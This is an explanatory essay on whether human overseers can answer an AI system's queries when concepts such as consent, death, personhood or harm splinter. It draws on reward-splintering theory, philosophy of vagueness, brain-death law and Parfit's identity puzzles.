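# Can human overseers answer an AI's questions when their own concepts break down?

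## What is an AI asking when a familiar concept no longer fits?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on overseers, people whose ratings or answers a system treats as guidance on what it should do. Some overseers rate a system's outputs during training, and others answer questions that the system raises while it works. A query is a question that an AI puts to an overseer because it cannot tell how a value concept, such as harm, consent or person, applies. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, often recommend querying when a system faces an unfamiliar situation. This recommendation assumes that the overseer knows the answer, but sometimes the overseer does not, and in some of those cases there may be no answer.

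In a hypothetical case, a care home uses an AI system to draft care plans. Twelve years ago, while she was well, a resident now in her eighties signed a statement refusing antibiotics if she ever had advanced dementia. She now has advanced dementia and seems content. She enjoys the radio and the garden, and she willingly takes whatever medicine the nurses bring. This week she has pneumonia. The system has learned from staff ratings that a good plan respects the resident's consent, so it sends the staff a query about whether treating her with antibiotics would respect hers.

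Consent was easy to judge for nearly everyone the home has looked after. A resident who accepted a tablet also understood what it was for, had signed nothing against it, and would have given the same answer a month earlier, so staff could rely on whichever of these was easiest to observe. This resident takes the medicine gladly, but she said no when she last understood the question. One nurse may count her acceptance as consent, while another may go by her earlier refusal. Philosophers have argued over dementia and earlier refusals for decades. The AI may have asked the nurses for a fact about their values that its training left out, or for a fact that does not exist.

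### Learning from ratings

The standard way to train language models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from where it started.

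Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about raters. Every answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by one unit, its chance rises to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two units raises it to about 88. Training uses the recorded choices to estimate the rewards that make those choices most probable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is noisy, subjective and different from rater to rater, but the formula treats noise as random variation around a reward that exists. A rater who values two answers equally and a rater who has no view of how they compare may both choose as if by tossing a coin, and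 the formula can represent this only as two equal rewards.

Asking people is slow and expensive, so designers let their systems choose the questions. In the original version of the method, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the system keeps several reward predictors and sends raters the comparisons on which the predictors disagree most. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) narrows the questions to features that the person's teaching neglected. For example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and steers it well clear of a laptop, but pays little attention to how close the mug passes to a bystander. The robot detects this neglect from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the bystander, and offers the teacher two paths that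 differ in distance to the bystander, with a note on what to look at. In simulation, starting from this corrected belief beat the standard approach by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions.

The mathematical model in the coffee experiment assumes a set of true preference weights, which the robot does not know, and treats every answer as evidence about them. This assumption is fair for the coffee task, because someone who forgot the bystander while steering the robot arm still does not want anyone scalded. The robot's query reveals a preference that the person already had but failed to show.

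### How a concept splinters

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes an account of how less tractable cases arise. His *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together: a sense of wellbeing, smiles, certain brain chemicals, a readiness to say "I am happy", and, in the background, a living body with a continuous identity. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, extends this claim to every human concept outside mathematics. A concept splinters when features that used to go together separate, so that several natural extensions of it conflict.

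Armstrong also gives a formal version, in which a model M consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model applies, and a probability distribution Q over those environments, which gives the odds of some features once others are known. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E is the range of ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law.

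A refinement of M is a second model, M′, that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard such as accuracy. A map q takes a detailed environment in M′ to the corresponding cruder environment in M, and several detailed environments may map to the same crude one. For instance, a model that includes the size of molecules divides "a litre of gas at standard pressure" into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

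Suppose the AI has a reward R that scores environments in the old model. It needs a reward R′ for the new one, and the minimum requirement is that nothing already settled should change:

R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every detailed environment e′ that corresponds to an old one

Armstrong calls any R′ that meets this requirement a refactoring of R. Most of the many possible refactorings are silly, so he considers only the natural ones, roughly those that are simple to state in the new features. If the natural refactorings agree, or nearly agree, across the whole new model, the reward has carried over. If they disagree, the refinement has splintered it.

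The worked example borrows a toy factory from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. The factory handles "rubes", which are red cubes, smooth, and dark when the lights go out, and "bleggs", which are blue eggs, furry, and luminous. An AI's reward is the number of rubes. At first its model contains only colour and texture; then it refines the model to include shape and glow. The reward might now count red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things, or any weighted mixture of them:

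R′ = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Each term counts the objects with that feature. As long as the features always occur together, every rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0 whatever the weights, so the extra features have not yet splintered the concept.

Then, among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, one red cube appears that is dark and covered in fur. It has every rube feature except smoothness, so the formula gives it α + γ + δ, which equals 1 − β. It is a full rube if only colour counts, three-quarters of a rube if all four features count equally, and not a rube at all if only texture counts. The past labels fit all of these weightings equally well, so they can't show which one is right.

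The definition depends on the word "natural". A reward that counts red objects except for this particular one also fits every past label, so without some restriction each new object would cause splintering. Armstrong admits that the definition uses loose terms, and he treats naturalness and splintering as matters of degree. Which rewards look simple also depends on the features one starts with. "Temperature" and "distance from normal temperature" carry the same information but make different rewards look simple. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he said he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. It does at least distinguish a richer model from a broken concept, which are easy to confuse.

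The order in which an AI learns features also matters. An AI that knows only about colour can extend its reward beyond the factory as "count red things", and that reward still extends without difficulty when the AI later learns about shape. But if the AI rechecks the factory labels using both colour and shape, they fit red things and cubes equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends checking for splintering against the original training situations. An AI that checks only against its latest extension will treat an early guess as settled and never ask about it.

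A feature can also split before the reward does. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI earns reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". It then notices that people who click also smile, so it could promote either clicks or smiles. The choice makes no practical difference as long as promoting one also secures the other, but it matters once smiling people leave without clicking and bored people click at random. Armstrong proposes to measure how far the rewards diverge by comparing what the AI could achieve on each candidate reward separately with what it could achieve by pursuing a weighted mixture of them. When the gap passes a threshold, the AI should act more cautiously or ask its overseers the question that best separates the candidates.

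*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives an example closer to current systems. Developers train a system to value transparency, by which they mean explaining its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers, an explanation can be clear without being faithful. The training cannot favour clarity or faithfulness over the other, because the distinction did not exist when the developers set the value. Consent in the care home has the same structure. The signed statement, the present willingness and the understanding correspond to colour, texture and shape, and the resident with pneumonia corresponds to the furred cube.

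### When the overseers' concept splinters too

A closely related problem has an older name, "ontological crisis". An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that an agent's goal may have no clear meaning after the agent replaces its ontology. For example, a machine's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not fundamental in a quantum model, and the model may not refer to them at all.

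De Blanc's attempted remedy was to find the map from new states to old ones that best preserves both models' predictions, then give each new state the value of the old state it maps to. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five places. The best map sent each end to the matching end and divided the middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places. The right-hand end kept its full value, as one would hope, but that goal was easy to translate. If the goal had been to stand on the old third place, the same map would have given the new middle place a value of about one half and the new fourth place full value. The procedure always produces a number, but for a goal like that it is hard to see what would make the number correct.

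De Blanc ended by observing that humans face such crises too. The entry *ontological crisis* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this theory began, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of goals. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophy of AI, thought this example too mild, since a world of people and matter is not so different from a world of gods, people and matter. Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its everyday picture of the world with particle physics, in which there are no coins. Human values also concern things that are not basic entities in physics, such as selves, other people and pains. People avoid the robot's problem by keeping the everyday picture and using physics where it helps. Dai doubted that this would still work if, in the future, people have numerous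 copies of themselves or merge into group minds, and took seriously the possibility that human values have no principled translation at all.

In Armstrong's factory, the human who labels the objects looks only at their colour, while the AI tracks four features. The human's answer about the furred red cube depends on why they were looking at colour. If the goal is to collect red things, the cube is a rube. If the goal is to collect palladium, which typical rubes contain and typical bleggs do not, somebody can open the cube to check. But colour may have been just the quickest sign of a rube, and the human may never have decided which feature mattered because no object had required it. In that case the human's concept splinters too, possibly when the AI explains why it is asking.

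Armstrong distinguishes two reasons for an AI to be unsure what people want. Their preferences may be genuine but "not expressed in sufficient detail", or they may be "fundamentally underdefined". The coffee mug is an example of the first, and the robot needs more feedback. In the second case, Armstrong argues, the AI has to find some way to resolve the ambiguity, knowing that asking for feedback is not enough. He thinks happiness will turn out to be underdefined. In his view, there is no answer to whether a being with no continuity of experience and no sense of identity would be happy, because people formed the concept in a world where those features came together and have yet to choose which of them to keep. Some answers are still plainly wrong, since a statue of a happy person is not happy on any reasonable extension of the concept.

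Armstrong asserts this more than he proves it. A critic could reply that the nurses do hold a view about consent that enough reflection would bring out, or that there is a correct answer about whether consent applies, whatever the nurses think. The history of science gives this reply some support, because a concept under strain often turns out to have a single successor. Armstrong's own example is energy, which survived the move from Newton to relativity in recognisable form. But temperature has two successors, the quantity in physics and the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one. So a splintered reward in the AI does not establish that the overseers have no answer. Establishing that requires a separate argument, which philosophers of language have pursued under the name of open texture, the idea that even a carefully defined concept leaves some possible cases undecided.

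The AI can't easily tell the two situations apart. Its reward predictors disagree when its data don't settle the question, which is true in both cases. The reply may not help either, since a nurse asked a yes-or-no question will probably answer yes or no, and the training procedure will record that answer exactly as it would record one about hot coffee.

Armstrong calls asking the human a practical stopgap for current systems, and thinks it is a bigger challenge to make sure the candidates include the right extension. The care home's query has the same problem with its options. The nurses can side with the signed refusal or with the willing patient, but they can't reply that consent has stopped being a useful guide to this woman's treatment and that something else, perhaps her comfort, should decide it.

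## Can such a question have no correct answer?

A nurse who cannot say whether giving antibiotics would respect the resident's consent may lack a fact. Perhaps the resident withdrew her refusal a year after signing it, in a letter that sits in a folder nobody has opened. The question may instead have a correct answer that no letter or conversation could reveal. Or it may have no correct answer, because neither the facts about this woman nor the meaning of "consent" settles it. The nurse would hesitate in all three cases, but searching for more evidence could resolve only the first.

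The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes a similar distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. A boy is a relative borderline case of obesity if people can't tell by looking at him but could tell by weighing and measuring him. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter. The entry's example of an absolute case is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Someone could know everything about the man and the axe and still not know what to say. According to the entry, such cases are most likely in unfamiliar situations, because people don't fully develop their criteria for cases they haven't needed to decide.

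This fits Armstrong's account of splintering, but like that account it does not prove that an answer is missing and not just overlooked.

### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper, "Verifiability", while arguing against the theory that statements about physical objects can be fully translated into statements about what people see, hear and feel. In passages quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* (2020), Waismann imagines checking the statement that there is a cat next door by looking at the animal, patting it and making it purr. He then asks what he should say if it later grew to a gigantic size. He could say that some cats grow that large or that the animal was never a cat, and the way people have used the word "cat" gives no reason to prefer either answer.

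His example of gold makes the same point about a more exact concept. In it, a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new sort of radiation. People had defined gold well enough to tell it from other metals, which was all they needed, and had not noticed the cases their definition left open. He calls a concept's exposure to such gaps "open texture".

In a passage quoted in *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020), Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. He called "heap" and "pink" vague because people's use of them fluctuates even for everyday things. "Gold" may not be vague in use, but it has open texture, which he described as "something like possibility of vagueness". A more accurate rule can remedy vagueness, but no rule can remove open texture. For example, a rule could set the number of hairs below which a man is bald.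 That would settle every ordinary borderline case, but it would still be unclear whether a person with two heads, one of them hairy, is bald.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. He often argues that a definition is incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance. But a failure of foresight is a limit on what people know, and a rule can settle cases that nobody foresaw. The definition of "even number" already covers numbers that no one has written down. People can also foresee a case and have no rule for it, as with the two-headed man. An example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, which Ogleznev (2022) retells in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, has the same difficulty. Austin wrote that if a goldfinch explodes or quotes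 Virginia Woolf, "we don't know what to say", which may be true even if there is a right thing to say.

A later definition avoids the problem by not mentioning foresight. In Shapiro's *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (2025), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Shapiro's best example comes from mathematics, although Waismann thought that mathematical concepts had no open texture. The mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed that in any polyhedron the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals two. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

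The frame is either a counterexample to Euler's theorem or not a polyhedron. Mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without a definition that either included or excluded such a shape, and Shapiro concludes that it was not determinate whether the frame counted. They had to decide, and some restricted the theorem while others looked for a more general one. Both approaches taught them a good deal of geometry. The example is persuasive because the frame's shape was never in doubt, so no measurement could have settled the question.

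According to Imocrante and Zanetti, Shapiro also holds that competent speakers may say that a word applies to an unsettled case, or that it doesn't, without misusing the word. He imagines 2,000 cards that shade from green to yellow so gradually that nobody can tell neighbouring cards apart. A group naming the colours in order may switch to "yellow" at any of many points. But if they call card 1,025 green, they must also call card 1,026 green or take back what they said about 1,025.

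On Shapiro's view, two nurses who answer the consent query differently may both be using the word correctly, as long as each treats nearly identical cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter. It says that someone who admits a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" has admitted that she does not know it is seaworthy, and should stop believing that it is. So the nurse may answer yes on Shapiro's view, but should withhold judgement on the encyclopedia's. On either view, the AI can't learn from her reply what "consent" already covered.

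### Three women and one word

Shapiro quotes the standard illustration with a human subject, from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. Technology allows one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to bring up the child. Blackburn thinks it "fruitless" to ask which of them is the real mother, because people did not make the word "mother" to decide between them.

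Philosophers use supervaluation to state precisely what remains true in such a case. Fine (1975) set it out in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, using an invented word for numbers. A number above 15 is "nice", a number below 13 is not, and there are no other rules, so 13, 14 and 15 are undecided. An admissible reading makes the word precise while fitting everything already settled. One such reading counts all three numbers as nice and another counts none of them. A claim is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. So "20 is nice" is true and "14 is nice" is indeterminate, but "14 is either nice or not nice" is true, because every reading puts 14 on one side or the other.

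Now suppose that Ana supplied the egg, Beth carried the pregnancy and Carol brought up the child. If "mother" has three admissible readings, one for each relationship, the rule gives these results:

| Claim | Egg | Pregnancy | Upbringing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is the child's mother | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| Ana, Beth or Carol is the child's mother | true | true | true | true |
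| The midwife is the child's mother | false | false | false | false |

One claim can be indeterminate while other claims that use the same word are not. For example, *The Specification Trap* divides consent into explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation, and an AI assistant may get a user's approval by manipulating them. If both are admissible readings of "consent", it is then indeterminate whether the user consented. But if the user refused without being manipulated, they did not consent on either reading.

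The second row of the table is strange. It is true that one of the three women is the child's mother, but it isn't true of any particular woman that she is the mother. Critics make the same complaint about "child". Every precise reading includes a last day of childhood, so the theory makes it true that there is such a day. Its defenders then have to add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that they don't really mean there is a sharp threshold.

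The results also depend on which readings count as admissible. If one of them requires a mother to stand in all three relationships to the child, this child has no mother on that reading, and the second row becomes indeterminate. People have also long called women who adopt children mothers, so the egg reading arguably doesn't fit settled use. Fine officially treats admissibility as a basic, undefined notion. Armstrong's definition of splintering relies on the word "natural" in much the same way, and in both cases someone has to judge which readings to take seriously.

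Under supervaluation, the nurse should answer "neither yes nor no", if the form has room for it. Treating the resident respects her consent on the reading that counts her present willingness, but not on the reading that counts her signed refusal. The nurse can still answer related questions firmly. If the resident had refused antibiotics in writing and now spat them out, giving them by force would not respect her consent on either reading.

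### A boundary that nobody can find

The epistemic theory of vagueness denies that any of this is indeterminate. It holds that distinctions such as bald and not bald are completely sharp, and that people don't know where the line falls (Wright 1995, *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*). Its best-known defender, the philosopher Timothy Williamson, regards borderline cases as cases of "unavoidable ignorance".

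The main argument for the theory starts from an old paradox. A one-day-old human being is a child. It seems that anyone who is a child one day is still a child the next. Applying that step repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a person 36,500 days old, or about a century, is a child. That is absurd, so the step must fail somewhere. In standard logic, this means there is a last day on which a person is a child. Williamson accepts this consequence, whereas other theorists revise the logic or, like Fine, reinterpret what the statement commits them to.

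Williamson then has to explain why nobody can find the last day of childhood. Part of his answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that knowledge needs a margin for error. People can't tell a child on that last day from the same person a day later, so anyone who called the person a child on the last day would be right only by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge. The location of the line also depends on how vast numbers of speakers use the word "child". Williamson compares this to long-term weather, where a tiny cause may have a large and unpredictable effect.

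Critics find it miraculous that rough, everyday words could draw such fine lines. Defenders reply that speakers don't have to draw the lines deliberately, since some meaning arises by default. Williamson suggests that if nothing makes a statement true, it is false. This rule fits the care home case awkwardly. If nothing makes it true that antibiotics would respect the resident's consent, and nothing makes it true that they would violate it, then both statements are false, but the nurses had assumed that treatment must do one or the other.

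The margin-for-error argument also suits "child" better than "mother", because childhood ends somewhere along a series of days that barely differ, while Ana, Beth and Carol differ in obvious ways. Someone who thinks the question about motherhood has a hidden answer would have to rely on the comparison with weather, and say that a slightly different history of usage would have made "mother" refer to a different woman.

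This theory would not help developers who train AI on ratings, although it fits their usual formula, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) points out that work on value alignment generally assumes that a precise description of people's preferences exists or is discoverable. The paper calls a gap in the system's knowledge of such a description "normative uncertainty", and contrasts it with "normative indeterminacy", where people have no prior standard or consensus. If Williamson is right, there is a precise fact about whether the treatment respects consent, but the raters cannot know it, so their ratings can't teach it to the system.

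Williamson holds that a judgement about a borderline case can still be true. Vecsey (2012), who disagrees, illustrates the view with a borderline bald man who has 3,831 hairs. A nurse who answers yes may likewise be right, but she would be guessing. Asking the rest of the staff would do little to turn her guess into knowledge, because they all face the same limit.

### Harm as something to discover

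A more hopeful reply is that the answer exists and people can find it. A chemist today could test Waismann's strange gold by checking whether its atoms have 79 protons. If they do, it is gold, whatever radiation it emits. People who used the word "gold" before anyone knew about protons were plausibly already talking about that element, although they couldn't have said what made it gold.

A moral realist, who believes there are moral facts independent of what people think, can treat "harm" in the same way. People learned the word from injuries, losses and pain. On this view, it refers to whatever real condition those cases share, and further work in ethics and psychology may show how far that condition extends. An unfamiliar case would then be like a strange metal, and the overseers' uncertainty about it would be little evidence of whether the question has an answer.

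The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some support for this kind of patience, since people who wrongly decide that a question is indeterminate stop looking for an answer too early. One can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. After the physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the question of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, many physicists stopped asking it.

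However, the realist needs an ethical counterpart to the ribs or the protons, and it is not obvious what that would be. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after someone chooses emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case qualifies. A realist could accept that there are several real kinds of harm, but then the question "is this harm?" would need to be split up before anyone could answer it, as "temperature" was. "Mother" is even less promising for the realist, since doctors may already know everything relevant about Ana, Beth and Carol.

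Lawyers have a related disagreement. Zeifert explains that H. L. A. Hart saw a "penumbra of debatable cases" around the settled core of a rule. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Ronald Dworkin would instead interpret new practices in light of the value that unites the old ones.

If the realist is right about consent, the nurse's answer is evidence, as an early chemist's opinion about a metal was. She can give her best judgement and her reasons. Both could be wrong, and so could everyone else's in the home, so the staff and the AI should stay ready to correct them. She should also hesitate to report that there is no answer, because that could be wrong too.

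### Torn between options

So far the question has been whether a concept applies. An AI may instead ask its overseers which of two plans is better, and that question can have no correct answer even when every word in it is clear. Wang (2025) discusses a famous example in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. A student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and found neither option better.

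When neither of two options is better, they need not be equally good, as the small-improvement argument shows. In the care home, let A be a course of antibiotic tablets and B be comfort care without antibiotics. A nurse who knows all the medical facts prefers neither. Now let A+ be the same antibiotic in a syrup that the resident likes better. The nurse prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equally good, she would have to prefer A+ to B as well, because anything better than one of two equal options is better than the other. But the nicer flavour does not resolve her difficulty, and she is just as torn between A+ and B. So neither A nor B is better, and they are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

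The formula that developers use to turn comparisons into rewards cannot represent this. Suppose raters choose A+ over A 73 per cent of the time, which gives A+ a reward one unit higher than A's, and split evenly between A and B, which gives A and B equal rewards. The formula then predicts that 73 per cent will choose A+ over B. If the raters split evenly between A+ and B instead, no set of rewards fits all three results.

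Wang argues that the problem affects any AI agent that works by optimising. An agent that adds up its goals into one score treats any two options as either equally good or one better than the other. Some designs instead list every option that no other option beats on all goals at once, but this list includes too much. It could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better for someone's enjoyment of cake, even though nobody finds that choice hard.

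The argument rules out a tie but not ignorance. A nurse who suspects that one plan is much better, but doesn't know which, would also stay torn after a small improvement to one plan. Wang responds that the student's choice would remain hard even if he could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field accept this, while a minority think ignorance explains all such hard choices. The minority disagrees with the majority in the same basic way that Williamson disagrees with Fine.

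The philosopher Ruth Chang describes options like the student's as "on a par". They are in the same neighbourhood of value but very different in kind, and it may matter a great deal which one a person chooses. Chang thinks that, instead of tossing a coin, a person facing such options can create a new reason by "putting your agency behind" some feature of one of them. The student might commit himself to being a son first, which would give him a reason to stay that he did not have before. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper with the same main title as the work of Dobbe and colleagues, quotes the passage in which Chang makes this argument.

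If Chang is right, a nurse whom the AI asks to rank the two plans has no ranking to report. She can say that she is torn, but this doesn't mean she thinks the plans are equal, so a form that offers only "A", "B" and "tie" will record her answer wrongly. She can also commit to one of the plans, but the commitment would be partly her own doing, and the AI would be mistaken to read it as a preference she held all along.

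### The same advice from rival theories

The nurse can reply without choosing between these theories. She can first ask herself what she would need to find out to know the answer. If she can name something, such as a later letter or the recollections of the daughter who witnessed the signature, somebody should find that out before she gives a verdict. If she can name nothing, Fine, Williamson and the moral realist agree that she does not know whether antibiotics would respect the resident's consent. On all three views, a bare yes would claim more than she knows, and an AI would be wrong to store it as a fact about consent.

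Once the ordinary facts are in, the realist still has a reason to keep investigating, but Fine and Williamson do not. If the nurse changes her mind next year, the realist would say she may have corrected a mistake, while Fine would say she has moved from one admissible reading to another and was not mistaken about consent either time. The AI can't tell which has happened from her two answers alone, so it would help to keep her reasons along with her reply.

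She may also be unsure whether this is a borderline case. "Borderline" seems to have borderline cases of its own, just as it is unclear when twilight begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence from the philosopher Diana Raffman that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Some nurses will probably do the same with consent and answer the query without hesitation, but their confidence won't show that they have seen something their colleagues missed.

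## Where have death, person, consent and harm already come apart?

The care home example is invented, but hospitals, courts and legislatures have faced real questions much like the one it raises, and philosophers have made up harder ones. In each case a machine, an illness or an unusual series of events separated features that people had always found together. Someone then had to decide whether a patient was dead, whether a person had survived, or whether anyone had consented or been harmed. Some of their answers have lasted for decades, though not always for the reasons given at the time.

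### Death after the ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors seldom needed to know which organ's failure made a patient dead. If breathing stopped, the heart and brain stopped within minutes, and if the brain stopped, breathing and heartbeat soon did too. Mechanical ventilators changed this by moving air in and out of patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Their hearts kept beating, because the heart can beat without signals from the brain. Hospitals now had patients who were warm and had a pulse but would never wake or breathe unaided.

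In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare such patients dead. Its report gave two reasons for needing a new criterion. The patients were a great burden on their families and hospitals, and outdated criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. These are reasons to settle the question, but they aren't evidence that the patients had died.

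By 1981, American states could adopt a model law called the Uniform Determination of Death Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states, developed it with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the act, a person is dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain".

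*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a Hastings Center commentary, explains that this time there was a biological argument. The act rested on the belief that the brain holds the body's functions together, so a body whose brain had died would soon die as well. That would have made brain death an early sign of the older kind of death. But some bodies go on living for years after the diagnosis. Jahi McMath has two death certificates, more than four years apart. In 2013, when she was thirteen, doctors in California declared her dead by the brain standard. Her family took her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject that standard on religious grounds, and she stayed on a ventilator there until 2018.

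Taken literally, the act's phrase "all functions" would also require doctors to check for more than they do in practice. Parts of the brain that release hormones may continue to do so in a patient who meets every standard test for brain death, but according to an article in Scientific American, no country requires doctors to check for this.

In 2021 the commission set up a committee to revise the act and invited more than 100 experts from medical, organ procurement, advocacy and other organisations. One draft replaced the loss of all brain functions with three things that doctors do test for: permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. Two Catholic bodies, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected that this would replace whole brain death with partial brain death. A survey of the organisations involved found support for changing the law but deep division over how (Medical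 Xpress, 2023). That autumn the committee stopped work. Its leaders wrote that they would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent", according to Heartland Daily News, but they scheduled no more meetings.

The 1981 wording is still in force, although its biological rationale has failed and many people who work with it would like to change it. Replacing it apparently requires people to agree on what death is, which isn't necessary for keeping it.

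The circulatory half of the definition has also become harder to apply. In an ordinary donation after circulatory death, a family agrees to withdraw life support, the donor's heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes and declare death, and surgeons remove the organs. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons block the arteries to the brain, and a pump outside the body restores oxygenated blood to the donor's abdomen, or to the abdomen and chest, so that the organs recover before they are removed. When the chest is included, the heart starts beating again inside the donor, as *Heart Transplantation and Donation After Circulatory Death in Children* describes.

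*The Evolving Role of Extracorporeal In Situ Perfusion Technology* sets out the critics' argument. Under the "dead donor rule", donors must be dead before surgeons remove their organs, and removing the organs must not kill them. Doctors declared this donor dead because circulation had stopped. If restoring circulation cancels that declaration, removing the organs kills the donor.

Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, argues that the procedure is morally required wherever it is feasible, and discusses the difference between irreversible and permanent loss. A loss is usually called irreversible if nobody could undo it, and permanent if nobody will. The pump could restart the donor's circulation, and does restart it in the chest and abdomen. Only the brain stays without blood, so the best defence is that the brain's circulation was the part that mattered all along.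 *The Bucharest International (ESOT) Consensus on Controlled Donation* (2026) accepts the procedure provided surgeons reliably prevent blood from reaching the brain.

They do not always succeed. In *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplants in the United States, reported verified but extremely rare failures. In OPTN's May 2026 *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, the president of its board advised surgeons to cut the arteries leading to the brain and let them drain, and not to use paralysing drugs, which could hide a movement or a breath. If the donor shows signs of life, staff should immediately return the donor to the care team. It is hard to call a death "irreversible" if doctors might have to withdraw the declaration in the operating theatre.

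AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the American organ procurement organisations, describes the procedure as starting only after the patient has died, which is the point in dispute. Britain halted the chest version in 2020 and kept the abdominal one, while Spain and the United States practise both. In November 2026 the American transplant system approved its first national policy on the procedure. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the policy does not address the ethical problem.

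### One person, two survivors

A person normally has one body, one brain and one continuous chain of memories and intentions, so we can use any of these to decide whether the woman at the door is the one who left this morning. The British philosopher Derek Parfit spent much of his career on cases that separate them. Some patients seem to have two separate streams of experience because surgeons have disconnected the two halves of their brains. The philosopher David Wiggins took this further and imagined a surgeon transplanting each half into a different empty skull. Two people wake up, each with half of the original brain and all of the original person's memories and character. Parfit (1995) told an interviewer that this case had drawn him into philosophy.

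Suppose I am the original person. I can't be both transplant recipients, because they are two different people. Saying that I am the one on the left rather than the one on the right would be arbitrary. Saying that I am neither is also strange, since I would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit (1993) held that in this case "we can ask what would happen to me" but that the question has no answer.

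He called such questions empty, meaning that their possible answers are different descriptions of the same outcome. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, compares the case with a political party that splits in two. Someone who knows which members went where, who kept the name and who got the money has nothing left to discover about which party is the original. This comparison works only if a person consists of a brain, a body and connected experiences. If a person is a soul, at least four different things could happen: the soul could go left, go right, somehow go both ways or cease to exist.

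Parfit's gradual case, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), involves no division. Surgeons replace some of my cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo. If they replace a few, I am still here, with one or two of her memories. If they replace all of them, the person on the table is a copy of Garbo and I am gone. A long series of possible operations lies in between, each barely different from the next. One can believe in a critical percentage of cells, as Williamson believes in a last day of childhood, or agree with Parfit that in the middle of the series the question of whether I am still here is empty.

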